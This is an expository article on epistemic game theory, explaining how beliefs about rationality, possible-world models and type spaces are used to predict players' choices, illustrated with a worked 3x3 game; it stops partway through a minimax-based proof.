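# Predicting the choices of rational agents with epistemic logic

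## What it means to predict a rational agent's choice

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what all of them do. Epistemic logic is the formal study of knowledge and belief. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists combine the two in epistemic game theory to work out which choices to expect from a group of rational agents, given what the agents want and what they believe about one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), the field investigates how assumptions about players' beliefs and rationality influence their choices.

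Predicting a rational agent's choice is difficult because choices and expectations depend on each other, whereas rain does not depend on the weather forecast. Suppose Ann and Bob must each act without hearing from the other, and Ann's best action depends on Bob's. To choose well, she has to predict what he will do. But his action depends on what he expects her to do, so she also has to predict his prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's example of a couple who lose each other in a department store. It does not help the husband to work out where his wife would go if she were shopping alone, because she is wondering where he will look for her.

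### Games, strategies and best responses

A game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a utility function for each player. A strategy is a complete plan of action. If everyone moves once and simultaneously, a strategy is a single action. Moves count as simultaneous if each player acts without having learned anything about the others' moves, even if they act hours apart. A strategy profile contains one strategy for each player and so fixes the outcome. Utility is a number that measures how much a player wants an outcome.

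In the running example, a game from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ann chooses a row and Bob a column. The first number in each cell is Ann's utility, the second Bob's.

| | r | l | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **y** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| **z** | 4, 0 | 0, 4 | 0, 0 |

If Ann were certain that Bob would choose l, she would expect 3 from x, 1 from y and 0 from z. So x is her best response to l, meaning that it does at least as well against l as any alternative. Likewise, y is her best response to c, and z is her best response to r. Bob's best response is l if Ann chooses x or z, and c if she chooses y.

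Ann is rarely certain what Bob will do. She has a conjecture, which assigns a probability to each of his actions, and she calculates the expected utility of each row by multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding the results. Suppose she gives l a probability of 0.6, c 0.3 and r 0.1. Then the expected utility of x is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.3 = 2.1, while that of y is 1.6 and that of z is 0.4. She is rational if she chooses x, the row with the highest expected utility given her conjecture, and the conjecture need not be accurate. In *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, Bernheim (1984) says that a player who doesn't know the others' strategies chooses rationally if a consistent system of beliefs can justify the choice, even if it turns out badly.

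Some actions are bad under any conjecture. Bob gets more from l than from r in every row (3 against 0, 1 against 0, 4 against 0), so l strictly dominates r, and a rational Bob never chooses r. None of Ann's rows is strictly dominated, since each is the best response to some column. But z is her best choice only if she thinks r is likely enough. An even mixture of x and y pays her 2 on average if Bob chooses l or c, and 0.5 if he chooses r. If she gives r probability p, the better of x and y is worth at least 2 − 1.5p, and z is worth 4p. So z can be her best choice only if p is at least 4/11, or about 36 per cent. Whether to expect z from Ann therefore depends on how likely she thinks Bob is to choose r, which no belief of his could justify.

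A pure strategy is one action chosen for certain, and a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions. In matching pennies, the usual example, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A player whose choice the opponent can foresee will lose, which is the standard reason for tossing the coin. A mixed strategy can also strictly dominate an action that no pure strategy dominates. Suppose one action yields 4 or 0 depending on what the opponent does, a second yields 0 or 4 in the same cases, and a third always yields 1. Neither of the first two strictly dominates the third, but a coin toss between them does, because its expected payoff is 2 whatever the opponent does.

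Whether real players randomise is disputed. Spohn (1982), in *How to Make Sense of Game Theory*, argues that a mixture of actions can never be better than every action in it, so a player need not consider mixtures as options. In matching pennies, someone convinced that the opponent will toss a fair coin does equally well by choosing heads, choosing tails, or tossing a coin. Spohn keeps mixed strategies as a formal device but interprets them as beliefs, so the probabilities on Bob's actions represent Ann's beliefs about what Bob will do rather than any randomising by Bob.

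A Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile in which every strategy is a best response to the others. The running example has two pure-strategy equilibria, (x, l) and (y, c), and a third in which Ann plays x and y with probability 1/2 each and Bob does the same with l and c. In the third, each of those four actions has an expected utility of 2 for the player who chooses it, while z and r each have 0.

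A solution concept is a rule that assigns a set of strategy profiles to each game; Nash equilibrium is the best known. One can read the set as advice to the players or as a prediction of what they will do. In *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*, Bonanno (2015) distinguishes solution concepts from algorithms and epistemic hypotheses, which people easily confuse with them. An algorithm computes a set of profiles, for instance by repeatedly deleting strictly dominated strategies. An epistemic hypothesis describes the players' state of mind, for instance that they have common belief in rationality, meaning that everyone believes that all the players are rational, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on without end. In epistemic game theory, one starts from such a hypothesis and works out which profiles it allows. This makes the premises of a prediction explicit, so anyone who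 doubts the prediction can say which premise they think is wrong.

### Three meanings of "expected choice"

One way to predict Bob's choice is to name the set of actions that cannot be excluded. Someone who knows the matrix and knows that both players are rational can exclude only r, which leaves six of the nine profiles. Further assumptions about what Ann and Bob believe may shrink the set. Such a prediction is wrong only if Bob chooses an excluded action. It does not indicate how often he will choose each of the remaining actions, so l and c need not be equally likely. Bernheim's rationalizable strategies, which a player can defend with a conjecture that fits everything the player knows about the others' rationality, form such a set. Bernheim argues that rationality alone can never narrow it further.

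A prediction can also be a probability distribution over Bob's choices. Ann needs one to decide what to do. If she has excluded r, then x is better for her when l is more likely than c, and y is better when c is more likely than l, so the set {l, c} alone gives her no reason to prefer either row. Assumptions about rationality limit her probabilities. For example, if she is sure that Bob is rational, she gives r a probability of zero. Within those limits, she has to base her probabilities on something else, such as how Bob or people like him have acted before.

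The most ambitious kind of expectation is a single forecast, such as that Bob will choose l. Bernheim uses these forecasts to keep examples short and calls them unrealistic. They also omit information that can matter. Suppose Ann gives l a probability of 0.4 and c and r 0.3 each. Her best guess is l, and the best response to l is x. But her expected payoff is 1.5 from x and 1.6 from y, so she should choose y, even though it does badly against l.

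A single forecast that the players hear and believe must also be an equilibrium, because otherwise at least one player has a reason to depart from it. If a commentator announced that Ann would choose x and Bob c, Ann would switch to y and Bob to l, and the forecast would be wrong about both. Bernheim thinks this condition is what recommends Nash's concept as a notion of equilibrium. In the running example, (x, l) and (y, c) are both equilibria, so the condition does not settle which one the commentator should announce. Spohn finds a deeper gap in the argument. The argument shows that if a public theory singles out one choice for each player, those choices form an equilibrium, but not that the players' rationality singles out any choices.

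### Who is predicting, and when

Ann predicts Bob's choice as a player in the game, while an outside observer predicts both players' choices without making one. She and the observer can be entitled to very different expectations. Suppose Bob is rational but Ann thinks he is careless, and she gives r a probability of one half and l and c a quarter each. Her expected utilities are then 1 for x, 1.5 for y and 2 for z. An observer who knows all this will rule out r for Bob and predict that Ann chooses z, because z has the highest expected utility given her mistaken beliefs about Bob.

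Spohn complains that textbook game theory blurred the line between what the theorist assumes about a player and what the theorist assumes the player assumes about the others. Supposing that Ann and Bob are rational is different from supposing that each believes the other to be rational. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker draws a similar distinction in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games* (1996), between the reasoning of the agents in a model and the reasoning of the theorist who builds it.

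A prediction also depends on when it is made. Game theorists distinguish three stages, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as degrees of disclosure without sharp boundaries. Before anyone has decided (*ex ante*), Ann knows the matrix and who is playing, and perhaps something about what Bob believes. After the decisions but before their disclosure (*ex interim*), she knows her own choice but is still uncertain about his. After disclosure (*ex post*), both choices are public.

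Most of the epistemic literature works at the middle stage because one can check there whether a player's choice was rational given that player's expectations. The final stage is poorly suited to this test because players can regret rational choices. Suppose Ann chose x because she was confident that Bob would choose l, while Bob chose c because he was confident that Ann would choose y. Each gets 1 when they might have had 3, and each now wishes they had acted differently, but both were rational. Some uncertainty also remains after the choices are disclosed. If Bob turns out to have chosen l, Ann still cannot tell whether he expected x or z, since l is his best response to either.

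### From assumed equilibrium to beliefs about rationality

The logical tools came from philosophy. Georg Henrik von Wright began the modern formal study of knowledge in 1951, and Jaakko Hintikka gave it its lasting interpretation in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) explains that, on this interpretation, an agent knows something if it is true in every possible world compatible with what the agent knows. If Ann's information is compatible with a world where Bob chooses l and another where he chooses c, she does not know which he will choose.

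In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, the economist John Harsanyi (1967) addressed the regress of expectations in games whose players do not know one another's payoffs. A player's first-order expectation is about the other's payoffs, the second-order expectation is about the other's first-order expectation, and so on without end. The number of expectations also grows quickly with the number of players. In a game of four, each player needs three first-order expectations and nine second-order ones. Harsanyi avoided this regress by giving each player a type, a label for that player's private information and beliefs, and supposing that a lottery with known odds assigns the types. He used types to model uncertainty about payoffs, and later authors used them to model uncertainty about what the other players will do.

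In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Aumann gave a definition of common knowledge that game theorists took up. Two people have common knowledge of an event if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. Aumann also proved that if two people start from the same probabilities and have common knowledge of their current probabilities for an event, those current probabilities must be equal. Morris Friedell had already analysed common knowledge mathematically in a 1967 report, and David Lewis had given it a full philosophical treatment in *Convention* (1969).

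Game theorists of the time were mostly refining Nash equilibrium. Many games have several equilibria, some of them implausible, and theorists usually added conditions to rule out the implausible ones, often based on intuitions about reasonable play. Spohn questioned the use of Nash equilibrium as the starting point. He assumed that each player maximises expected utility, then added belief in the other's rationality level by level. He found that in two-person zero-sum games, these assumptions fully determine the players' choices in some games but exclude no choices in others.

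Two years later, Bernheim and Pearce independently published the idea of rationalizability in the same issue of *Econometrica*, Pearce in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection* (1984). Pearce asked what the players' rationality and information imply about the outcome of a game, and concluded that they do not always imply a Nash equilibrium. Bernheim argued that assuming Nash play means assuming something about the players' expectations, which may be plausible in one game and implausible in another. *From classical to epistemic game theory* (2014), a history of this shift, examines why game theory took so long to analyze the players' reasoning, and looks for the explanation in the field's earliest results.

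Stalnaker later stated the philosophical position behind this work most plainly. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he denies that decisions involving other agents need a special concept of rationality. An agent has degrees of belief about what others will do, just as she does about the weather or an accident, because all of these are "facts about an uncertain world". Bob's utilities matter to Ann only as evidence that, together with her beliefs about his rationality, helps her predict what he will do. The view remains influential, and *From Decision Theory to Game Theory* (2025) still treats each game as a collection of one-person decision problems, though it is debatable whether a fellow deliberator's choice is only an uncertain fact.

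If Stalnaker is right, the payoff matrix is an incomplete description of Ann's problem. Bonanno likewise says that matrices in general leave out what the players choose and what they believe about each other's choices. To predict whether Ann will choose z, we need to know more than the nine cells above. We need to know how likely she thinks r is, and what she believes about Bob that makes her think so.

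## Modelling what the players know, believe and do

An epistemic model adds to the payoff matrix a set of possible worlds, each of which specifies what Ann and Bob choose and what each of them knows or believes. Logicians call such structures Kripke models, after the philosopher Saul Kripke. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aumann introduced them to game theory in *Agreeing to Disagree*.

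### Worlds and information

A model of the running example starts with a list of worlds and a strategy profile for each. The obvious list has nine worlds, one for each cell of the matrix. In the world (x, l), for instance, Ann chooses x and Bob chooses l.

Next, for each player, we group together the worlds that the player cannot tell apart. Every world belongs to exactly one group, so the groups form a partition. Each group is called an information cell. If the actual world is in a given cell, the player knows only that it is in that cell.

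If all nine worlds formed a single cell for Ann, she would not know her own choice. That would suit the stage before anyone has decided, but at the middle stage Ann has made up her mind. In a model of the middle stage, each player must therefore make the same choice at all the worlds in any one of that player's cells. The simplest way to ensure this is to let the rows of the matrix be Ann's cells and the columns Bob's. At (x, l) Ann then knows that she has chosen x, and for all she knows Bob may have chosen any column.

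An event is a set of worlds. "Bob chooses l" is the event consisting of the three worlds in column l. A player knows an event at a world if the event holds at every world in the player's cell there. If Π_A(w) stands for Ann's cell at the world w, the event that Ann knows E is

K_A(E) = {w : Π_A(w) ⊆ E}.

K_A(E) is itself a set of worlds, so Bob can know it too, and K_B(K_A(E)) is the event that Bob knows that Ann knows E. At each of the nine worlds, Bob knows that Ann knows which row she has chosen, but he does not know which row it is, and Ann knows that he does not know.

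That last piece of knowledge is a substantive assumption about Ann that nobody chose to make. A mutual friend may have told Bob what Ann is going to do, and Ann may suspect this. Nine worlds are too few to represent her suspicion properly, because each row contains only one world for each of Bob's choices. His choice would therefore have to reveal whether the friend had told him.

We can fix this by adding a tenth world, w*, with the same strategy profile as (x, l). Bob's cell at w* contains only w*, so he knows that Ann chooses x. Ann cannot tell w* from the other worlds in row x, so her cell for that row grows to four worlds, and at (x, l) she no longer knows whether Bob knows her choice. Since (x, l) and w* have the same profile and differ only in what Bob knows, a strategy profile is not enough to specify a world.

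*An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) gives an everyday example. Bob is going to be late for an interview with Alice and has left a message asking a friend to warn her. The friend does not hear the message in time, but Bob cannot be sure of that. He therefore considers two worlds possible. He is late in both, but Alice knows this in only one of them.

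One question about the partitions is whether, to say that Ann knows that Bob knows something, one must also assume that she knows how his worlds are divided into cells. In *Interactive epistemology I* (1999), Aumann asked why the partitions may be taken as commonly known, and found an answer in the syntactic approach, which starts from sentences about who knows what instead of from worlds. *Interactive and common knowledge of information partitions* argues that common knowledge of the partitions is not an additional assumption. This is plausible because, if Ann is unsure what Bob has been told, the modeller adds worlds in which he has been told different things. Her uncertainty about his information then becomes ordinary uncertainty about which world is actual.

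### Axioms for knowledge and belief

A partition cannot represent a player who is wrong, because the actual world always lies in the player's own cell. A more flexible device uses arrows. For each player, draw an arrow from w to v if at w the player considers v possible. The player believes an event at w if it holds at every world the arrows from w lead to. Partitions are the special case in which arrows link every world in a cell to every world in the same cell, itself included. The pattern of the arrows determines which principles hold:

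| Principle | Meaning | Condition on the arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Whatever Ann knows is true | Every world has an arrow to itself (reflexive) |
| Consistency | Ann does not believe a contradiction | Every world has at least one arrow leading from it (serial) |
| Positive introspection | If Ann believes something, she believes that she believes it | If arrows lead from w to v and from v to u, one leads from w to u (transitive) |
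| Negative introspection | If Ann does not believe something, she believes that she does not | If arrows lead from w to both v and u, one leads from v to u (Euclidean) |

Conditions on the arrows can guarantee principles about belief. For example, transitivity guarantees positive introspection, the principle that an agent who believes E also believes that she believes E. Suppose Ann's arrows are transitive and she believes E at w, and let v be any world she considers possible at w. Every world she considers possible at v is also one she considers possible at w, so E holds at all of them. She therefore believes E at v. Since this is true for every such v, she believes at w that she believes E.

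Knowledge in the partition model satisfies all four principles. The usual model of belief drops truth and keeps the other three, so players can be mistaken about each other. Bonanno constructs a five-world model of a different game. In one of its worlds, player 1 chooses A, convinced that player 2 will choose e, and player 2 chooses g, convinced that player 1 will choose D, so neither player considers the actual world possible.

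Players still cannot be mistaken about their own choices. Suppose Ann chose x but believed that she had chosen y. The model requires anyone who chooses x to believe that she does, so Ann would believe that she had chosen both. Her beliefs would then be inconsistent, because a player makes exactly one choice.

These principles idealise the players, and negative introspection is probably the hardest to accept, because someone who has never thought of a possibility does not know that she is ignorant of it. The game theorist Dov Samet showed that when agents are ignorant of their own ignorance, their information no longer forms a partition. The models also make an idealisation that does not depend on the arrows, which is that players believe every logical consequence of what they believe. If E is a subset of F, then F holds wherever E does, so a player who believes E also believes F. It is also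 common knowledge among the players that they all believe the consequences of their beliefs.

### Adding probabilities

A model without probabilities supports only a weak test of rationality. Bonanno counts a choice as irrational if some other choice does better at every world the player considers possible. In the nine-world model, only Bob's choice r, which is strictly dominated, fails this test.

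A sharper test requires each player to have, at each world, a probability distribution over worlds. This distribution gives zero probability to every world outside the player's current information cell and is the same at every world inside it, so players are certain of their own probabilities. In Ann's conjecture, the probability of l is the total probability she gives to the worlds where Bob chooses l. Her expected utilities are then calculated as before. The event that Ann is rational, RAT_A, is the set of worlds where the strategy she chooses has the highest expected utility, ties included. The event that both players are rational, RAT, is the set of worlds in both RAT_A and RAT_B.

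Here is one way to fill in probabilities for the ten-world model.

| Cell | Probabilities | Expected utilities | Is the choice rational? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, x | (x, l) 0.4; w* 0.2; (x, c) 0.3; (x, r) 0.1 | x 2.1; y 1.6; z 0.4 | yes |
| Ann, y | (y, l) 0.2; (y, c) 0.8 | x 1.4; y 2.6; z 0 | yes |
| Ann, z | (z, l) 0.25; (z, c) 0.25; (z, r) 0.5 | x 1; y 1.5; z 2 | yes |
| Bob, l, not told | (x, l) 0.6; (y, l) 0.4 | l 2.2; c 1.8; r 0 | yes |
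| Bob, l, told | w* 1 | l 3; c 1; r 0 | yes |
| Bob, c | (y, c) 1 | l 1; c 3; r 0 | yes |
| Bob, r | 1/3 for each world in column r | l 2.67; c 1.33; r 0 | no |

Ann is rational at all ten worlds, and Bob at all except the three in column r, so RAT contains seven worlds. Ann's choice of z is rational only because she gives a probability of one half to one of the three worlds where Bob is irrational.

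In the row for y, Ann assigns probability 0 to (y, r), although that world is in her information cell. She is certain that Bob will not choose r, but her information does not rule it out, and at (y, r) she is wrong. Game theorists usually define belief as probability 1, which is weaker than knowledge because it can be false. The worlds a player considers possible are now those with positive probability, so the arrows lead only to them.

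Bob at (x, r) knows that he is choosing badly, because his choice and his probabilities are the same throughout his cell. This is odd, since he may still be able to change his choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats it as a real question how a player should react when she learns that she did not choose rationally.

One can also generate such probabilities by giving each player a prior distribution over all the worlds and updating it on the cell the player is in. In a finite model suitable priors always exist, but they may differ between players. No common prior could produce the table above. When Ann chooses x she gives (x, c) a probability of 0.3, so a common prior would have to give that world a positive probability. Bob would then also have to give it a positive probability when he chooses c, but in the table he gives it zero.

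### Mutual and common belief

An event is mutual belief if every player believes it. Let B(E) be the event that Ann and Bob both believe E. Applying B again gives B²(E), the event that both believe that both believe E, and so on upwards. Common belief requires every level at once:

CB(E) = B(E) ∩ B²(E) ∩ B³(E) ∩ …

At (y, c) in the ten-world model, both players are rational. Ann divides her probability between (y, l) and (y, c), and Bob is certain of (y, c). Both worlds are in RAT, so each player believes that both are rational. Each also believes that the other believes this. But Ann does not believe that Bob believes that she believes he is rational, so mutual belief in rationality fails at the third level. She gives probability 0.2 to (y, l), where Bob gives 0.6 to (x, l). At (x, l), Ann gives 0.1 to (x, r), where Bob is irrational.

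Tracing paths between worlds replaces the infinite list of conditions for common belief. There is a step from one world to another whenever some player at the first gives the second positive probability. An event is common belief at w if and only if it holds at every world reachable from w in one or more steps. If Ann in row y became certain of (y, c) by moving a probability of 0.2 to it from another world, no path from (y, c) would lead anywhere else. Rationality would then be common belief there, with all the missing levels restored.

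Common knowledge is defined in the same way, with knowledge in place of belief, so the steps may go to any world in a player's cell, whatever its probability. It is harder to achieve than common belief, and it must be true, whereas a group can have common belief in a falsehood. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a dinner date. Ann emails the date to Bob and he reads the message. Both now know the date, but Ann does not know that Bob knows it. Bob replies, and when Ann has read his reply she knows that he knows, but he cannot tell whether she has read it. Each further email adds a level of knowledge but leaves the next one missing, so a telephone call would work better.

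Common belief in rationality also implies rationality in a world model like this one. Ann knows her own choice and probabilities, so she cannot believe she is rational unless she is. The implication does not hold in models that include only her beliefs about Bob.

### Belief hierarchies and types

One can also write down the layers of belief directly, as a belief hierarchy, instead of finding them by moving between worlds. Ann's first-order belief is her conjecture about Bob's strategies. Her second-order belief is a joint distribution over Bob's strategies and his possible conjectures about her. Her third-order belief adds his second-order beliefs, and so on. If Δ(X) is the set of all probability distributions over X, and S_A and S_B are Ann's and Bob's strategy sets, then her first-order belief is in Δ(S_B) and her second-order belief is in Δ(S_B × Δ(S_A)).

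Ann's second-order belief has to cover Bob's choices and conjectures together, because a belief about whether someone is rational is a belief about how their choices relate to their expectations. Dekel and Siniscalchi (2015), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, illustrate this with a coordination game. Suppose Ann and Bob both want to match, and Ann thinks Bob equally likely to choose heads or tails. She also thinks it equally likely that he is certain she will choose heads and that he is certain she will choose tails. These two beliefs don't determine whether she thinks he is rational. She might think that he chooses whichever side he expects her to choose, in which case she is certain that he is rational. She might instead think that he chooses the opposite side, in which case she is certain that he is irrational.

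A hierarchy should also be coherent, meaning that its levels agree wherever they overlap. If Ann's first-order belief gives l a probability of 0.6, her second-order belief must also give l a total probability of 0.6. *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Common Knowledge* (Brandenburger and Dekel, 2014) shows that a coherent hierarchy also induces a belief about the other players' hierarchies. We can therefore treat the infinite sequence as a single object, as Harsanyi's types require.

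A type space lists some types for each player and gives each type a probability distribution over pairs consisting of a strategy and a type of the other player. Adding up the probabilities of the pairs that contain each of Bob's strategies gives Ann's conjecture about what he will do. Looking up the types in those pairs gives her beliefs about Bob's conjecture. These look-ups can continue forever, so a player of any type reasons to infinite depth. Kets (2021), in *Bounded Reasoning and Higher-Order Uncertainty*, objects that real players may stop after a few levels, and generalises type spaces to allow for this.

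### A worked type table

The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a type space for the running example in which Ann has two types and Bob has three.

| Type | Probabilities over the other's choice and type | Expected utilities | Rational choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | (l, b1) 0.5; (c, b1) 0.5 | x 2; y 2; z 0 | x, y |
| a2 | (c, b1) 0.5; (r, b2) 0.5 | x 0.5; y 2; z 2 | y, z |
| b1 | (x, a1) 0.5; (y, a1) 0.5 | l 2; c 2; r 0 | l, c |
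| b2 | (x, a1) 0.25; (y, a1) 0.25; (x, a2) 0.25; (y, a2) 0.25 | l 2; c 2; r 0 | l, c |
| b3 | (x, a1) 0.5; (z, a2) 0.5 | l 3.5; c 0.5; r 0 | l |

Expected utilities depend only on the conjectures. Type a1 assigns probability 0.5 to each of l and c, so her expected utility is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2 from x, 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 from y, and 0 from z. Type a2 assigns probability 0.5 to each of c and r, so her expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 from x, 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2 from y, and 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2 from z.

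Bob's types b1 and b2 have the same conjecture, which gives x and y probability 0.5 each. For both types, l is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2, c is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, and r is worth 0. Type b3's conjecture gives x and z probability 0.5 each, so l is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.5, c is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, and r is worth 0.

The rational strategy-type pairs are (x, a1), (y, a1), (y, a2) and (z, a2) for Ann, and (l, b1), (c, b1), (l, b2), (c, b2) and (l, b3) for Bob. The Stanford Encyclopedia leaves out (y, a2), although y and z both give a2 an expected payoff of 2 and its definition requires only that no alternative do better. The omission does not affect which types are certain that the other player is rational. Type a2 is not certain that Bob is rational, because she gives probability one half to (r, b2), and r is never rational. Type b2 is not certain that Ann is rational,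 because he gives probability one quarter to (x, a2), and x would give a2 an expected payoff of only 0.5. The other three types are certain of the other player's rationality. One can then ask which of them are certain that the other player is certain of theirs, and eliminate further types round by round.

The table also shows that types with the same conjecture can have different higher-order beliefs. Types b1 and b2 agree exactly about what Ann will do, and the same choices are rational for both. But b1 is certain that Ann expects l and c equally, while b2 thinks this is only as likely as her expecting c and r. An observer who knew only Bob's conjecture and choice could not tell which type he was.

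### Choosing a model

World models and type spaces can represent the same beliefs. *Structure-preserving transformations of epistemic models* (Bach and Perea, 2023) gives procedures for converting each into the other. In the conversion from worlds to types, each of a player's information cells becomes a type whose beliefs are the player's probabilities in that cell. The ten-world model becomes a type space with three types for Ann and four for Bob. In the other direction, the Stanford Encyclopedia makes one world for each combination of types and strategies, so the five-type table becomes a model with 2 × 3 × 9 = 54 worlds, and both players are rational at 20 of them. Bach and Perea prove that their conversions preserve belief hierarchies and any common prior.

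Converting a model and then converting it back may not return the original. Suppose Bob has one type and two actions. The world model needs a separate cell for each action, because Bob must know what he does, and converting back turns these cells into two types with identical beliefs. Bach and Perea show that removing such duplicates eliminates the mismatch. They attribute the mismatch to the fact that a type specifies only how a player thinks, while a world also specifies what the player does.

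The difference matters for prediction. In the ten-world model, Ann chooses x whenever her conjecture is 0.6 for l, 0.3 for c and 0.1 for r, so Bob cannot consider it possible that she has this conjecture but chooses z. In a type space, any type can go with any strategy, so b2 can suspect that Ann has the beliefs of a2 but chooses x. A model that ties strategies to beliefs restricts what players may do, and the restriction is then common belief among the players. Dekel and Siniscalchi prefer type spaces because they would rather state any such restriction explicitly.

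They also want an observer to be able, at least in principle, to discover the beliefs in a model by offering the players bets. Ann could bet on Bob's action, Bob on Ann's action and her bets, and so on. It is hard to use bets to discover a player's beliefs about her own choice, so they leave those beliefs out. The other bets also need care, because they change the payoffs and so may change what the players expect. Since the model omits Ann's beliefs about her own choice, she can believe that Bob is rational, and that he believes she is, but still choose irrationally. Someone working with type spaces therefore has to assume rationality as well as common belief in it.

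A type space is usually better for working out which choices a set of beliefs permits, and it is far more compact than a model built from possible worlds. Possible worlds are more convenient for questions about who has learned what, or about the difference between knowing something and merely being certain of it.

With either kind of model, it is easy to build in beliefs that nobody meant to assume. The first nine worlds made it common knowledge that no one had told Bob about Ann's choice. In the type table, both of Ann's types give c a probability of exactly one half, so every type of Bob is certain that she does, and this is common belief. All three of Bob's types likewise give x a probability of exactly one half. These numbers were presumably chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, but the players in the model take them for granted about each other.

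The Stanford Encyclopedia calls these substantive assumptions and notes that finite models always contain some. They are not always a fault, since they can reflect the context of a game, as Adam Brandenburger and Amanda Friedenberg suggest in a passage it quotes. That context, such as the game's history or conventions, leads the players to rule out certain beliefs. If Ann and Bob have met a hundred times and he has never chosen r, a model in which no type of Ann expects r may describe them well.

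The same matrix and payoffs also appear at every world, so the players' utilities are common knowledge. Bonanno considers this a demanding assumption when utilities measure attitudes to risk, because Ann must then know how Bob would rank every possible gamble over the outcomes as well as how he ranks the outcomes.

An observer can mistake the effect of a restriction for a consequence of rationality. Suppose the observer gives Ann a single type, certain that Bob chooses l, and gives Bob a single type, certain that Ann chooses x. If both are rational, the model predicts only (x, l). Another observer could replace l with c and x with y, and would predict (y, c) with equal confidence. To find out how much of a prediction comes from rationality, an observer has to add types until the players can hold the beliefs that the first model excluded, and check whether the prediction still holds. It is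 harder to say whether a single model can contain every possible belief, and the answer depends on how the model represents beliefs.

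## Ruling out choices in games where players move at once

An observer often knows the payoff matrix but not the players' beliefs. If the observer assumes that the players are rational and have common belief in rationality, the observer can rule out some choices whatever else the players believe. In a finite game, the observer can find all of these excluded choices from the payoffs alone.

### Deleting strategies in rounds

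The procedure is called iterated elimination of strictly dominated strategies. In each round, the observer deletes every strategy that does worse than some other pure or mixed strategy against every remaining combination of the opponents' strategies. The procedure stops when no more strategies can be deleted.

In the running example Bob's r goes first, because l pays him more in every row. Once column r is gone, Ann's z pays 0 against both l and c. Both x and y pay more than that in each column, so z goes in the second round. This leaves a smaller game:

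| | l | c |
|---|---|---|
| **x** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **y** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

Here every strategy is a best response to one of the opponent's, so the procedure stops with four of the original nine profiles.

The observer can rule out r by assuming only that Bob is rational. A rational Ann might still choose z if she expected r, so to rule out z, the observer must also assume that Ann believes Bob is rational and knows his payoffs well enough to see that r is bad for him. Ann's belief that Bob is rational is a first-order belief about rationality, and the observer doesn't need to assume any higher-order ones in this game.

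Ann does not have to be certain that Bob is rational. As calculated earlier, z can be her best choice only if she gives r a probability of at least 4/11, so she will avoid z if she thinks the probability that Bob is rational is above 7/11.

According to Bach and Perea's *Incomplete Information and Iterated Strict Dominance*, in a finite game the procedure stops after finitely many rounds, always leaves each player at least one strategy, and gives the same result whatever the order of deletions. The order does not matter because a strictly dominated strategy stays strictly dominated after the opponents lose some of their strategies, so an observer who overlooks a deletion can make it later. Weak dominance, which allows ties, lacks this property. In an infinite game, the procedure may leave the players with no strategies. For example, if two players each name a whole number and receive that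 many dollars, each number is strictly dominated by the next, so the first round deletes them all.

### The same rounds in the type table

The five types from the previous section show how the players' beliefs produce these deletions. The observer now deletes pairs of a strategy and a type. The first round keeps the pairs in which the strategy is rational for the type. Each later round keeps a pair only if its type assigns probability 1 to the other player's pair being one that survived the previous round.

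| Round | Ann's remaining pairs | Bob's remaining pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (x, a1), (y, a1), (y, a2), (z, a2) | (l, b1), (c, b1), (l, b2), (c, b2), (l, b3) |
| 2 | (x, a1), (y, a1) | (l, b1), (c, b1), (l, b3) |
| 3 | (x, a1), (y, a1) | (l, b1), (c, b1) |

Round 2 eliminates types a2 and b2 because neither is certain that the other player is rational. Type b3 survives round 2 because he is certain that Ann is rational. But he gives probability one half to (z, a2), and a2 chooses z only because she thinks Bob may irrationally choose r. So b3 does not believe that Ann believes he is rational, and round 3 eliminates him. A fourth round changes nothing, because a1 and b1 give positive probability only to each other's remaining pairs.

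The strategies left are x, y, l and c, the same as in the matrix. Round 3 removed a type but no strategy, since b1 can also choose l. It also removed one reason for choosing l, which is that Bob gets 4 from l if Ann chooses z. Higher orders of belief can therefore change how strongly Bob favours a strategy even when they do not change which strategies he might choose.

### Dominance and conjectures

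The procedure uses payoffs but not beliefs, while rationality was defined in terms of a player's conjecture. A lemma connects the two. Let X be the set of the opponent's remaining strategies, or of combinations of remaining strategies if there are several opponents. Then some pure or mixed strategy strictly dominates a strategy s relative to X if and only if no conjecture over X makes s a best response. The lemma assumes that a player's conjecture stays the same whichever of her own strategies she is considering.

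For the easy direction, suppose a mixed strategy m has a higher expected payoff than s against every element of X. Then m also has a higher expected payoff than s under any conjecture over X, because that payoff is an average over the elements of X. The expected payoff of m is in turn an average over the pure strategies in the mixture, so at least one of them must have a higher expected payoff than s. Hence s is not a best response to any conjecture over X.

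The other direction is harder to prove. If no conjecture supports s, then some strategy does better than s under each conjecture, but the strategy may differ from one conjecture to the next. We need a single mixture of strategies that does better than s under every conjecture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* uses John von Neumann's minimax theorem to show that one exists.

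Imagine a zero-sum game in which Ann chooses one of her strategies and an adversary chooses an element t of X. The adversary then pays Ann the difference between what her strategy earns against t and what s would have earned. If Ann uses the mixture m and the adversary uses the mixture q, her expected gain is

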